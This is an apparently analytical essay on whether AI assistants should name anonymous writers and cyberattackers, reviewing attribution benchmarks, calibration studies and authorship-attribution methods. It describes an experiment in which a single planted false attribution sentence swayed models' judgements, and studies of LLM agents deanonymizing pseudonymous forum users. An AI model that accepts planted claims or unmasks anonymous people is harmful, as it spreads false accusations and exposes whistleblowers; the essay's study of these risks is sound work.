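Such a search used to take a security team, but language models are making it easier. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) reported that AI agents could connect some pseudonymous accounts on a technology forum to the people behind them, which might take a human investigator hours. Many people who post under a false name have relied on nobody having the time to identify them.

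An assistant that takes this harm seriously would not only leave out the colleague's name. It would also not suggest that the IT department trace the file, which the other approaches recommend. It could write:

> I won't try to identify who wrote this letter. If the writer was reporting wrongdoing in good faith, identifying them could expose them to retaliation, and in many countries the law protects them. I can help you with the accusations. The letter mentions three payments and a spreadsheet, so someone outside the managers' chain of command, such as an auditor, could check whether the payments were made.

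Some anonymous writers send threats or blackmail, and a recipient may need to know quickly whether the writer lives nearby. Police can obtain account records, which are much better evidence than writing style. The assistant can help the recipient preserve the messages and report them without guessing at a name.

### When many reports rest on one investigation

The second view assumes that a reader can judge a list of other people's conclusions, which is difficult if the list doesn't show whether some of them copied the others. Suppose group A has a 20% chance of having carried out an attack, and a security company is four times as likely to blame A if A did it as if someone else did. One company's attribution raises the chance to 50%. If three companies investigate independently and all blame A, the chance rises to 94%, but if two of them adopted the first one's conclusion, it stays at 50%.

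It is hard to establish how often companies copy one another. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,308 cyber threat intelligence (CTI) reports published over two decades. It measured how much publishers' information overlapped on the same threat actors' target countries and industries, motives and techniques. The overlap between two publishers averaged 1.3%. Among the 30 largest publishers it averaged 23.4%, and a few pairs exceeded 75%.

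These figures do not show widespread copying, despite the paper's title. The researchers think similar pairs probably see the same threats. A low overlap does not prove independence either, because a company can take a name from a rival and add its own list of victims. Detecting copying would require tracing where each company got the name, which the study did not attempt.

Its more important finding for an assistant is that about 55% of the threat actors appeared only once in the reports on attacks and attackers. For those actors, a sourced answer can offer only one opinion. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers had to assume that different names meant different groups. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), which compares public databases of hacker groups, warns of the same problem with names. Suarez-Roman and colleagues counted news sites and government agencies as publishers,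 along with security companies. An assistant that searches the web will find the same mixture, and a news article about ESET's conclusion is not a second investigation.

In the Polish case, ESET and CERT Polska investigated independently. ESET studied the malware while CERT Polska traced the servers, so a reader can learn something about the evidence from their disagreement. Britain and EU member states blamed the same Russian agency in July 2026, but a reader cannot tell how many of them investigated. Without published evidence, counting their statements as more than one attribution would be unwise. An answer that reports others' conclusions should therefore say what each investigator examined, or that this is unknown.

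The assistant may also misread the sources. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had three recent models extract the hacker groups, software flaws and attack techniques from real threat reports. The two cheaper models found nearly all the right groups, but only about 30% of the group names they listed matched the reference answers. Across all three kinds of information, about two-thirds of the wrong items were things a report mentioned only as background, and only about 1% had no support in the text. The scoring counted some relevant items as errors because the reference list left them out.

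*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which software treats two groups as connected because one report mentions both. ESET's article on Poland mentions UAC-0099, which had helped Sandworm in Ukraine. A careless summary could present that group as a suspect in Poland.

When Qian also inserted a single false attribution into reports that a model had judged confidently, the model's judgement changed in at least 95% of the 45 cases. One planted or mistaken sentence on a web page could therefore change the name that an assistant reports. Users could catch many of these errors if the assistant quoted the sentence in which the investigator makes the attribution and linked to it.

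### What is lost by keeping quiet

Critics of both views point out that naming people is often lawful and useful. In 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat identified two suspects in the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, as Russian military intelligence officers. British police had published only the names on the men's passports, which they believed were false. They later reached the same conclusion as Bellingcat. An assistant that refused to discuss who the men were would have withheld legitimate journalism about a serious crime.

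The first view does not require that refusal. The assistant can check an investigator's reasoning, look for other explanations and point out weak links, while the investigator decides whether to publish and takes responsibility for the result. But a manager hunting for the letter's author could get the same help by saying he is a journalist, so the assistant has to consider who would be identified as well as the stated purpose. Identifying two men whom police already wanted for attempted murder is different from identifying an employee who criticised the boss.

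Reporting only published attributions can also protect the powerful, because what the assistant says then depends on who publishes. Suarez-Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly commercial and largely based in Western countries. Such companies sell to Western governments, so an assistant that repeats only their conclusions will probably name Russian and Chinese agencies more readily than American or British ones. The rule also helps governments that publish accusations without evidence, because the assistant passes on those accusations even if it would have found them weak. This is a good reason to let an assistant criticise the sources it reports, especially when the accused is a state.

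The last objection is that people who get no name from an assistant will look for one elsewhere. Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025), journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that social media users and live television filled the void with false information in the hours after Kirk's death. But CBS News found that chatbots were adding to the false information, and in the Canadian's case Grok had taken the name from exactly the kind of source that the objection warns about. An assistant can decline to name anyone and still answer the question. On the day after the shooting, it could have written:

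> The authorities have not released a suspect's name. They took two people into custody on the day of the shooting, but neither was the shooter. Other names are circulating online, and I won't repeat them because no official source has confirmed them. This may change within hours, so it's worth checking the FBI's latest statement.

Some users will still go to social media, but they will at least know that the names they find there are unconfirmed. They would not have learned this from a bare refusal.

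### Why one rule need not fit every suspect

The arguments for withholding a name depend on who would suffer if it were wrong, and whether they could answer the accusation. This suggests different defaults:

| Accused | What a wrong name can do | Default when the evidence is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Cost them their job or safety, with little chance to reply | No name, unless police or a court have formally named them and the user needs it |
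| Public official | Damage a career, though the official can reply publicly | Well-sourced allegations about official conduct, with any denial |
| Company | Drive away customers and cost employees their jobs | Sourced reports, and analysis of the public evidence |
| State | Help to justify sanctions or retaliation | Sourced reports, and the assistant's own estimate |
| Group label | Send defenders after the wrong methods | The assistant's own estimate |

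The public needs to discuss allegations against officials to hold them to account, so a rule as strict as the one for private people would do harm. But Nyhan and Reifler's experiment with an invented senator suggests that innuendo harms officials too. An assistant can explain what prosecutors have alleged and what public records contain, but it should not add its own suspicion that a minister took a bribe.

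Companies vary too much for an assistant to decide whether to name one by its legal form alone. A multinational has lawyers and a press office to respond to an accusation, but the children's programming school in Vladivostok, whose server the attackers in Poland used, could lose its pupils if parents heard that it had taken part. An assistant should treat a small firm much like a private person, particularly when the only evidence is an internet address.

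States have no presumption of innocence when someone attributes a cyberattack to them, and they can answer publicly. Another opinion from a chatbot will rarely matter to a foreign ministry. A government deciding whether to retaliate should not rely on a chatbot, but a citizen who wants to understand the news has good reason to ask for an estimate. The assistant should distinguish the state from its people, because a judgment that Russia's FSB probably carried out an attack gives no reason to suspect a Russian colleague.

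Withholding a group label such as Static Tundra would hamper defenders and protect almost no one. That changes once someone ties the label to individuals, as CrowdStrike tied the username "cpyy" to Chen Ping, because naming a member of the group accuses a person.

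## How well models name hackers, and whether they know when they are wrong

An assistant that names the most likely culprit has to be right fairly often, or most of its accusations will be false. If it gives probabilities, they also have to be well calibrated. An assistant that only reports other people's conclusions needs neither ability, though it still has to read its sources correctly. The choice between these approaches therefore depends partly on how well models attribute cyberattacks, which is one of the few parts of the dispute that experiments can help settle.

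### Taking the name out and asking for it back

Researchers test a model by removing the group's name from a published report on an attack and asking the model to restore it. CTIBench (Alam, Bhusal, Nguyen and Rastogi, 2024), a collection of tasks in cyber threat intelligence, introduced this test for language models. It has 50 attribution cases, each with a placeholder for the attackers' name.

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues built a newer set of 100 cases in *AthenaBench* (2025, revised February 2026). They had GPT-5 rewrite each report as a list of facts, replacing the group's name with "they" and dropping every sentence that mentioned another group. People then checked the lists for giveaways, such as a description of APT28 as "the Russian GRU hacking group".

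One summary describes attackers who controlled their malware through Google Sheets and Google Drive and spread it from free web hosting services. It names three malicious programs (VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS) and lists several exact web addresses. The correct answer is APT41.

GPT-5 named the right group in 39% of the cases, the best result among 12 models. GPT-4o did so in 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31%, and the smallest open model in 15%. Random guessing would do far worse, since MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists more than 160 groups. But GPT-5 also answered 92% of the same benchmark's multiple-choice questions about cyber threats correctly, so a model can evidently know a lot about hackers and still fail to identify them more often than not.

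The 39% comes from only 100 cases, so GPT-5's true success rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 49%. Alam and colleagues also didn't give the summaries to human analysts, so it is unclear how many cases a specialist could have solved.

### Did web search help the model reason?

With web search, GPT-5's score rose from 39% to 63%. The extra information may have helped the model weigh the clues, or the model may have found the report with the name still in it.

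Alam and colleagues paraphrased their sources to make the answers harder to look up. But a paraphrase doesn't disguise a word like TOUGHPROGRESS, and a search for it would probably soon turn up a page that attributes it to APT41. In another of their tasks, the model had to recommend a defence against an attacker who plugs a remote-control device into a computer. GPT-5 got this wrong without search. With search, it answered correctly and cited a page of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that the benchmark uses for its answers to that task.

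This makes look-up the more likely explanation for much of the gain, but doesn't prove it. A better experiment would block access to the original reports, or replace the malware names with neutral labels, and measure how much of the gain remained. Even the 39% may include some look-up, because GPT-5's training data could have contained some of the reports and their attributions.

Looking up the answer is often what a user needs, but it means the 63% is better evidence of how well assistants report published attributions than of how well they make their own. We can also infer little from the score about unsettled cases, where there may be no report to find, or several that disagree.

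Some attribution systems are designed to rely on look-up. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a set of cooperating AI agents that rewrite the analyst's question, search databases of known threats and write a justification for the name they choose. The paper reports "high attribution consistency" on recent attacks. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a system that keeps finding the same mistaken report will keep giving the same wrong name.

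### Newer models, and scores that depend on the marking

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on both tests for an audit published in September 2026. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | CTIBench, exact group only | CTIBench, related groups also count | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
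| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 32% | 62% | 14% |

In one CTIBench case, Llama 3.3 named Transparent Tribe, but the report named SideCopy. CTIBench lists the two groups as related, so the answer counts in the middle column but not in the one before it. Whether it deserves credit depends on the user, because a related group's name might tell a defender something useful but would lead a prosecutor to accuse the wrong people.

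The gap between the two tests is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 named the exact group in 74% of cases on CTIBench and 33% on AthenaBench, so credit for related groups cannot fully explain it. Berriche and colleagues mostly blame differences in marking, including how each test treats aliases. Memory may also contribute, because CTIBench's cases are older and the reports behind them have had longer to enter a 2026 model's training data. If so, the high scores on CTIBench partly measure recall of old attributions, which does not help with a new attack.

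The tests also rank models differently. The audit compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.24. The same model can also get very different scores on the same benchmark. Alam and colleagues report 26% for Llama 3.3 on AthenaBench, while the audit reports 0%. The audit found many cases across security benchmarks in which a model lost points because of its answer's format or a setting in the test software, so a score near zero may not mean that a model knows nothing.

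The newest models in the table come from the generation before GPT-6. Today's models may be considerably better at this, and these results don't show a limit on what AI can do. But a developer who wants an assistant to name hackers has to consider the 47% as well as the 86%.

### Choosing from a list, and recognising a false flag

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* gave models the easier task of choosing the attacker from a list of candidates. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time, Gemini 2.5 82%, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and Grok-2 53%. GPT-5 scored 39% on AthenaBench. The list surely explains some of that difference, since it rules out most wrong answers, but it may not explain all of it, because the cases also differ.

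*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which bases its test on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, says that analysts "almost never" attribute a breach by picking from a list of options. In its own, more realistic task, models use an article about an incident to write a profile of a threat actor, and experts grade the profile for accuracy, clarity and use of sources. A good profile is useful to an analyst, but it doesn't show that the model could have identified the group.

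The 2025 study that used lists of candidates also asked models whether a clue was a false flag. It graded them by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's alarms that were correct with the share of real false flags it caught. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50. If half of the cases were false flags, a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, so GPT-5 may have done little better than that. An assistant with this record should not tell a user that it has ruled out a false flag.

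The researchers also looked at why models go wrong. One cause is spurious correlation, where a model treats a coincidence as evidence. For example, models sometimes took the presence of Mimikatz, a hacking tool anyone can download, as a sign of one particular group. In another case, reports linked the same servers to several campaigns attributed to a group called MuddyWater, although the targets and malware differed. A model that relies on the shared servers would wrongly treat the campaigns as one operation. Models can also default to naming a well-known group whenever the malware is used by several groups.

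Across all the study's tasks, conflicting or outdated sources caused trouble for general-purpose models in about 36% of cases, compared with 20% for spurious correlations. That is a bad sign for disputes like the Polish one, where the sources conflict. The percentages are approximate because language models sorted most of the failures into types and people checked only a small share.

False flags may also become easier to make. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) examines whether AI agents can copy the working habits of known hacker groups. If they can copy them accurately, someone who wants to frame a group may need little more than a description of its methods. A test built from older reports would not show how well models attribute attacks once habits are that easy to fake.

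### Reading a name and remembering facts

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024, on a simpler task than attribution. The 350 full reports they used covered 86 groups and averaged about 3,000 words. Earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs, which contain less to confuse a model.

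In the extraction tasks, a model read a report and picked out facts such as the group responsible. The report normally contains the name, so the model only has to find it. In the generation tasks, the model got a group's name and a short description, and had to supply facts about the group from memory. None of the tasks asked the model to identify an unnamed attacker. The table shows precision, the share of a model's answers that were right, when the models had no worked examples to follow:

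| Fact to supply | Where the answer comes from | Precision, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Group responsible | The report | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | The report | 72–77% |
| Group's country | Mostly memory | 70–78% |
| Group's type, such as criminal or state-backed | Mostly memory | 2–50% |
| Software flaws the group has exploited | Mostly memory | 10–21% |

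Even when given the report, a model got the group wrong about one time in nine. The main difficulty is that reports mention other groups as background, and sometimes they omit the right name. Qian, who used the same collection, found a few reports that use only an operation's codename, such as "Operation Armageddon".

The country result matters more for an assistant that works from memory. If it identifies the right group but gets the country wrong a quarter of the time, it will accuse the wrong government that often. The 2% score for a group's type probably understates the models' ability. Gemini's score rose from 2% to 54% when its instructions included a few examples, so many of its earlier errors may have come from unfamiliarity with the researchers' labels rather than a lack of information about the groups.

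Mezzi and colleagues also asked each model the same questions ten times, with its randomness set as low as possible. They describe the models as inconsistent, but the range they calculated for each score was narrow, at most 2 percentage points wide for extraction and 6 for memory. These ranges describe average scores, and a model could score 84% twice while making different mistakes each time. A user asking about one attack needs to know whether the model would give a different name if asked again, and the averages don't show that.

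### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence. For each group, they find the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

Suppose a model names attackers in 100 cases. In 60 of them it is 90% confident, and it is right in 45, or 75%. In the other 40 it is 50% confident, and it is right in 22, or 55%. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is:

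(0.6 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.11

A score of zero is perfect. The measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the model showed both in this example.

Developers also need to check whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, because a model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If GPT-5 had attached "39% confident" to every name it gave on AthenaBench, its calibration error would have been zero, because it was right 39% of the time. But users would have had no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

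Mezzi and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in an answer by multiplying the probabilities it had assigned to each piece of the text. These probabilities were available for only this one of the three models. The calibration error was 0.16 for finding a group's name in a report, 0.19 for giving its country from memory and 0.45 for giving its type from memory. Attempts to improve the model's answers mostly increased the error. Adding examples to the instructions raised it to 0.38 for countries, and extra training on similar reports raised it to 0.25 for groups' names.

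Users see only what a model writes, so in October 2026 Qian tested the confidence that models state, asking them to rate each extracted item from 0 to 100. The two cheaper models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, rated nearly all their answers 80 or higher. Calibration errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 across hacking groups, software flaws and attack techniques, and the much stronger GPT-6.1-Sol did no better. Strict marking made the models look less accurate than they were, but they were still overconfident after Qian corrected for this.

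Qian then compared stated confidence with two other signals. One was how often a name came up when the model read the same text five times, and the other was how often the name appeared in the report. For each signal, Qian took the 30% of extracted names with the highest values and checked how much more often they were right than the whole set:

| Signal | Gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gain for GLM-5.3-Flash |
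|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 4 points | 32 points |
| Agreement across five readings | 18 points | 23 points |
| Number of mentions in the report | 34–37 points for both models | 34–37 points for both models |

Counting mentions worked best because a report usually repeats the name of the group it is about. Asking the model to rate its confidence helped with GLM but hardly at all with DeepSeek, so a developer would have to test this for each model. The signals can also fail among the highest-ranked answers. When Qian ranked group names by agreement across readings, 11 of the top 13 were wrong.

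None of the signals could detect a false statement in the report. In Qian's experiment with planted sentences, DeepSeek accepted an invented attacker in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, and the models were about as confident in false items as in true ones. Agreement between readings shows only that the model interprets the text consistently.

These signals could help a security team decide which extracted names to check first, but they would be a poor basis for telling a user how likely a group is to be guilty. Qian's experiment did not score attribution, and the best signal could easily mislead in a real dispute. After the Polish attack, an assistant that counted mentions across a dozen news articles repeating ESET's conclusion would become very sure that Sandworm was responsible, even though the repetition added no new evidence.

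### The answer key is somebody's opinion

Tests like AthenaBench use reports that name the hackers, with the names removed, so they leave out investigations that ended without a conclusion. An assistant would find questions about those investigations the hardest to answer well.

The "correct" answer is also usually a security company's label, which may be wrong. A test case based on ESET's report on the Polish attack would have Sandworm as the answer, while one based on CERT Polska's report would have Static Tundra. A model that gave the same reply to both would fail one of them, however sensible its reasoning. A test case based on an early report on Olympic Destroyer might reward a model for blaming North Korea.

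Answers are also hard to mark because companies use different names for the same group. Qian found that DeepSeek's precision at extracting groups rose from 39% to 57% once the marking accepted aliases, such as "Winnti Group" for APT41. A table of aliases cannot fix every case, because companies draw the boundaries of groups differently. Dragos describes ELECTRUM as overlapping with Sandworm, and it isn't obvious whether a test should treat the two names as the same answer.

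Some evidence suggests that labels are at least consistent. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) combined two collections of malware and found that 99% of the 514 samples in both had matching labels. But both collections could have taken a label from the same report, so the agreement doesn't show that the labels are true. Berriche and colleagues used an automated web search to check 998 answers, from several kinds of security test, that most models had disputed, and it confirmed errors in 238. For attributions, this check has the same weakness, because the search will often just find the company's report again.

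In these tests, an analyst has also already selected the facts that matter, whereas a user may paste in thousands of lines from a log file. AthenaBench drops every sentence that mentions another group, which removes much of the evidence for rival suspects. A case about Static Tundra, for example, would lose CERT Polska's discussion of how far the attack resembled Sandworm's earlier work.

AthenaBench's instructions also don't let a model decline to answer. The model must name "the threat actor you believe is responsible" and end with a line containing only that name. GPT-5 therefore had to guess even when it had almost no evidence. In ordinary use it might have declined some of those cases, so the 61% of wrong answers could exaggerate how often it would falsely accuse a group. The test can't show whether it would have declined the cases it got wrong.

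The instructions in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* are better in this respect because they tell the model to reply that it needs more context if the evidence is insufficient. But the study scores the choice of attacker by plain accuracy, so a justified refusal gets no credit when the answer key contains a name.

### A test for unsettled cases

The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closest to what is needed, although it used conventional malware classifiers rather than a language model. They trained separate classifiers to recognise each of 12 groups' malware. If no classifier's confidence was high enough, the system gave no name. The researchers then tested the system on malware from groups absent from the training data.

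An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the groups it was trained on. When the researchers left the Gorgon Group out of the training data, the classifier attributed many of that group's samples to APT28 or APT29. Analysts suspect that the Gorgon Group is based in Pakistan and the other two in Russia, so the error could have pointed investigators to the wrong country. The system that could decline to answer made 87% fewer wrong attributions on groups it was trained on, but also 14% fewer right ones.

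In the hardest version of the test, 87% of the samples came from 60 unfamiliar groups. The system declined to name a group for 94% of those samples. It named a group for 70% of the samples from the 12 familiar groups, and was usually right when it did.

Even so, many of its names would have been wrong. Out of 1,000 samples in those proportions, 870 would come from unfamiliar groups, and the system would wrongly name someone for about 52 of them. It would also name a group for about 91 of the other 130. Even if all 91 of those names were right, more than a third of its names would be false accusations. In another version, only 27% of the samples came from unfamiliar groups, and by the same calculation about 3% of the names would be false accusations. Developers therefore need to know how often users ask about attackers that the model has never encountered, as well as how often it declines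 to name them.

A test for assistants should also include unfamiliar groups, cases with planted evidence and cases where the decisive clue is missing. The model should be able to answer "unknown" or spread its probability over several suspects and "someone else". Researchers could grade the probabilities with the Brier score. When they ask for a single name, they could add a point for a right answer, subtract one for a wrong answer and give zero for declining.

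Suppose a test adds one point for each correct attribution, subtracts one for each wrong one, and gives zero when a model declines to answer. A model that names a group in all 100 cases and is right in 39 would score −22. A second model that declines half of the cases and is right in 35 of the other 50 would score +20. The first model would rank higher on plain accuracy (39% against 35%), even though it made 61 false accusations and the second made 15. The one-point penalty is only an example, and it should be larger if the accused is a named person.

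The test should also use attacks that happened after the model's training ended, and let the model search only pages published before investigators found the answer. Researchers could record its probabilities in the first week of an investigation and score them if a court case or confession later established who was responsible, though this would happen in few cases.

Researchers can learn from the rest by changing the evidence they give a model. For the Polish attack, they could provide CERT Polska's findings with and without the match to Static Tundra's servers. The model's confidence that Static Tundra was responsible should fall sharply without the match. If they add ten news articles that only repeat ESET's conclusion, its confidence that Sandworm was responsible should hardly change.

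## How well models name authors and sources

A model that can't identify hackers from their methods can often look up a report that names them. Nobody has published the name of the anonymous letter's writer, so the model has only the writing to judge from.

### Three answers about happiness

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tests how well models can infer who wrote a short text. Three community college students, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, had answered an extra-credit exam question by hand: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee gave all three answers to six models and asked each to match every answer to an age and sex and state its confidence from 0 to 100. This is easier than naming a person, since the models only had to match three texts to three labels.

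The answers run against stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote formally that happiness "has numerous interpretations depending on the person", while the 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for an ice hockey team. Lee ran 1,081 sessions in July 2026 and analysed all but six, which contained duplicated replies. The first two columns of figures cover all three answers, and the last two cover only the 17-year-old's:

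| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Right about the 17-year-old, choosing from labels | Right about the 17-year-old, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

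The bottom three models did about as well as random matching, which would get a third of the answers right. They mostly attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model and one of the least confident, while DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident.

Confidence was little better as a guide to which of a single model's answers were correct. Lee measured the correlation between confidence and correctness, which is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if a model is more confident when it is wrong. The correlation was weak for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on average, but its confidence did not help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

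For the last column of the table, Lee removed the labels and asked the models to estimate each writer's age. An estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Accuracy fell partly because estimating an age is harder than choosing from three options, but the fall also suggests that the models had relied on the list to rule out alternatives. A user who asks "Was it Anna or Ben?" also narrows the options for the assistant, so its answer may look more expert than it is.

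Small changes to the question also affected accuracy. When Lee said that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy dropped from 94% to 69%. Saying that they came from a written survey caused no such drop. A sentence reminding the models that people adapt their writing to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

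After most sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. A model can evidently explain its mistakes perceptively and still be poor at the task, so a user shouldn't trust an attribution just because the reasoning sounds self-aware.

Three texts are enough to show that a confident model can be badly wrong about a writer, and that models released within months of each other can differ greatly, but not how often this happens. Asking about the same three answers hundreds of times measures how consistently a model solves one puzzle, and Lee chose a puzzle designed to mislead. Even the correlations may mostly reflect which of the three texts was easiest for each model. Lee did not test people, who might have made the same mistakes. The students' signed originals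 are lost, so nobody can check the ages against them.

### Who gets credit for a quotation

A model may identify the author of a published quotation from memory. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models remember some groups of authors better than others. Because famous authors are easier to recall, the researchers matched authors across groups by fame, which they measured by the number of Google results for each name.

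One of their two sets has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Eleven models answered without web search and, in nearly all cases, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

When asked simply who wrote a quotation, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right about 25–27% of the time on the first set and 21–23% on the second. At least six of the 11 models scored under 10% on both. In the first set, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate on quotations by White men than on those by any other group.

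Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, without asking for the author's name. GPT-5.1 left out the author for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. In one example, it named a White author but not the equally famous Alice Walker, although it correctly identified both when asked directly.

The researchers then gave the models five quotations with their authors' names, always including the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now failed to credit the right author for at most about 2% of the quotations by any group in the first set. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15% of the quotations by White men and 26% of those by Black women. A real web search would help less, since it might not find the quotation or might find it under the wrong name.

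The matching is imperfect because Google counts are a rough measure of fame, and two language models supplied the race and gender of authors missing from the database Wikidata, though a check of 200 authors found errors in only 1%. Still, the gap between White men and the other groups appeared in every model. An assistant that leaves out a name to be cautious can protect someone from a false accusation, but leaving out the name of a quotation's author denies that person credit, and this may happen more often to some groups than to others.

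### When the true author is not on the list

When the true author may not be among the candidates, researchers let a program return "none of these". The program scores how well each candidate's known writing matches the disputed text, and returns "none of these" if the top score is below a threshold.

The developers set the threshold using texts they kept out of training. They try different thresholds on these texts and choose the one that best balances naming the right author against rejecting texts by people who aren't on the list. They have to apply it to every text, because in real use nobody knows whether the author is on the list. A high threshold protects innocent candidates but also makes the program miss some authors who are on the list.

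Because raw scores are hard to compare between texts, Miralles-González and colleagues measured how far the top candidate stood out from the other candidates for the same text. On fan fiction, their best method chose the right author 89% of the time when the author was always on the list, and accuracy was 76% when the author could be missing. On a noisy collection of corporate emails, which are closer to the anonymous letter, their best result was only 24%, even with the author always on the list.

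This is another reason for staff to paste in emails from several colleagues, since an assistant with only one person's emails cannot tell whether that person's writing stands out.

The people most at risk of a false match may be those who are demographically similar to the true author. Lee cites a 2025 study in which Wyss and Overdorf tested authorship programs on social media posts. They found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates, but when they removed the author, the programs tended to choose someone from the same demographic group. If a young woman wrote the letter and nobody supplied her emails, suspicion could fall on another young woman in the office.

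### Naming the AI model behind a text

Some of the most thorough tests with missing authors use texts written by AI. Researchers can generate as many of these as they like and know which model produced each one.

Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MULTIGHOSTBENCH*, had five models write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether each attribution method rejected its books or blamed one of the other four. The scores below are averaged F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect. The first method counts patterns of letters, punctuation and words. The second is XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network that the researchers trained to recognise the five models:

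| Method and language | Books by known models | Books by a model left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern counting, English | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pattern counting, Italian | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, English | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Italian | 0.96 | 0.20 |

XLM-RoBERTa was excellent at telling known models apart but poor at recognizing when a book came from an unfamiliar one. In English, its score on unfamiliar models fell from 0.49 with one to five training books per model to 0.33 with 10 to 30. Greco and colleagues suggest that with more training the network becomes too confident and assigns unfamiliar models' books to models it was trained on.

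Pattern counting did better partly because its threshold was stricter, but the threshold also lowered some of its scores. In German, it identified known models perfectly without a threshold but scored only 0.80 with one. On books in unfamiliar genres, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.66.

Its success may also not carry over to other tests. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 325 English books written by ten models. Pattern counting scored 0.96 on known models but 0.28 on unfamiliar ones, with large differences between repeated runs. A good result on one test is therefore weak grounds for letting an assistant say "none of these".

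Shetty and colleagues also developed a method called TRACE. It runs the book through a small language model and measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. TRACE then records how often a predictable word follows another predictable word, how often a surprising word follows a predictable one, and so on. These frequencies differ slightly between AI models, and TRACE names the model whose frequencies are closest to the book's. The best version scored 0.58 on unfamiliar models. Two versions correctly rejected every book by ten human authors, which no other method the researchers tested did. But TRACE is unproven on texts shorter than about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as a one-page letter.

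Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, worked with texts of about 90–220 words. They trained a separate version of a language model to imitate each of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral. To attribute a text, their system, ATLAS, checks which imitation assigns each word the highest probability, and limits the influence of any single word. It identified the right family 99.7% of the time when the topics and model versions were familiar. Accuracy was 98% on new topics, 84% on new model versions and 74% when both were new. Companies release new versions every few months, so the lower figures are a better guide to real use.

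ATLAS also had to choose one of the five families, so it would have attributed a text by any other company's model to one of them. Ko and colleagues then trained it only on texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini, let it reject all three, and tested it on texts by seven widely used models from other companies. It rejected at most 0.4% of each model's texts, and attributed 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT and 85% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. One possible explanation is that a company trained its model on a rival's output, but the researchers did not assume this. A user who asks whether Claude wrote a text could get a confident "yes" when Kimi wrote it.

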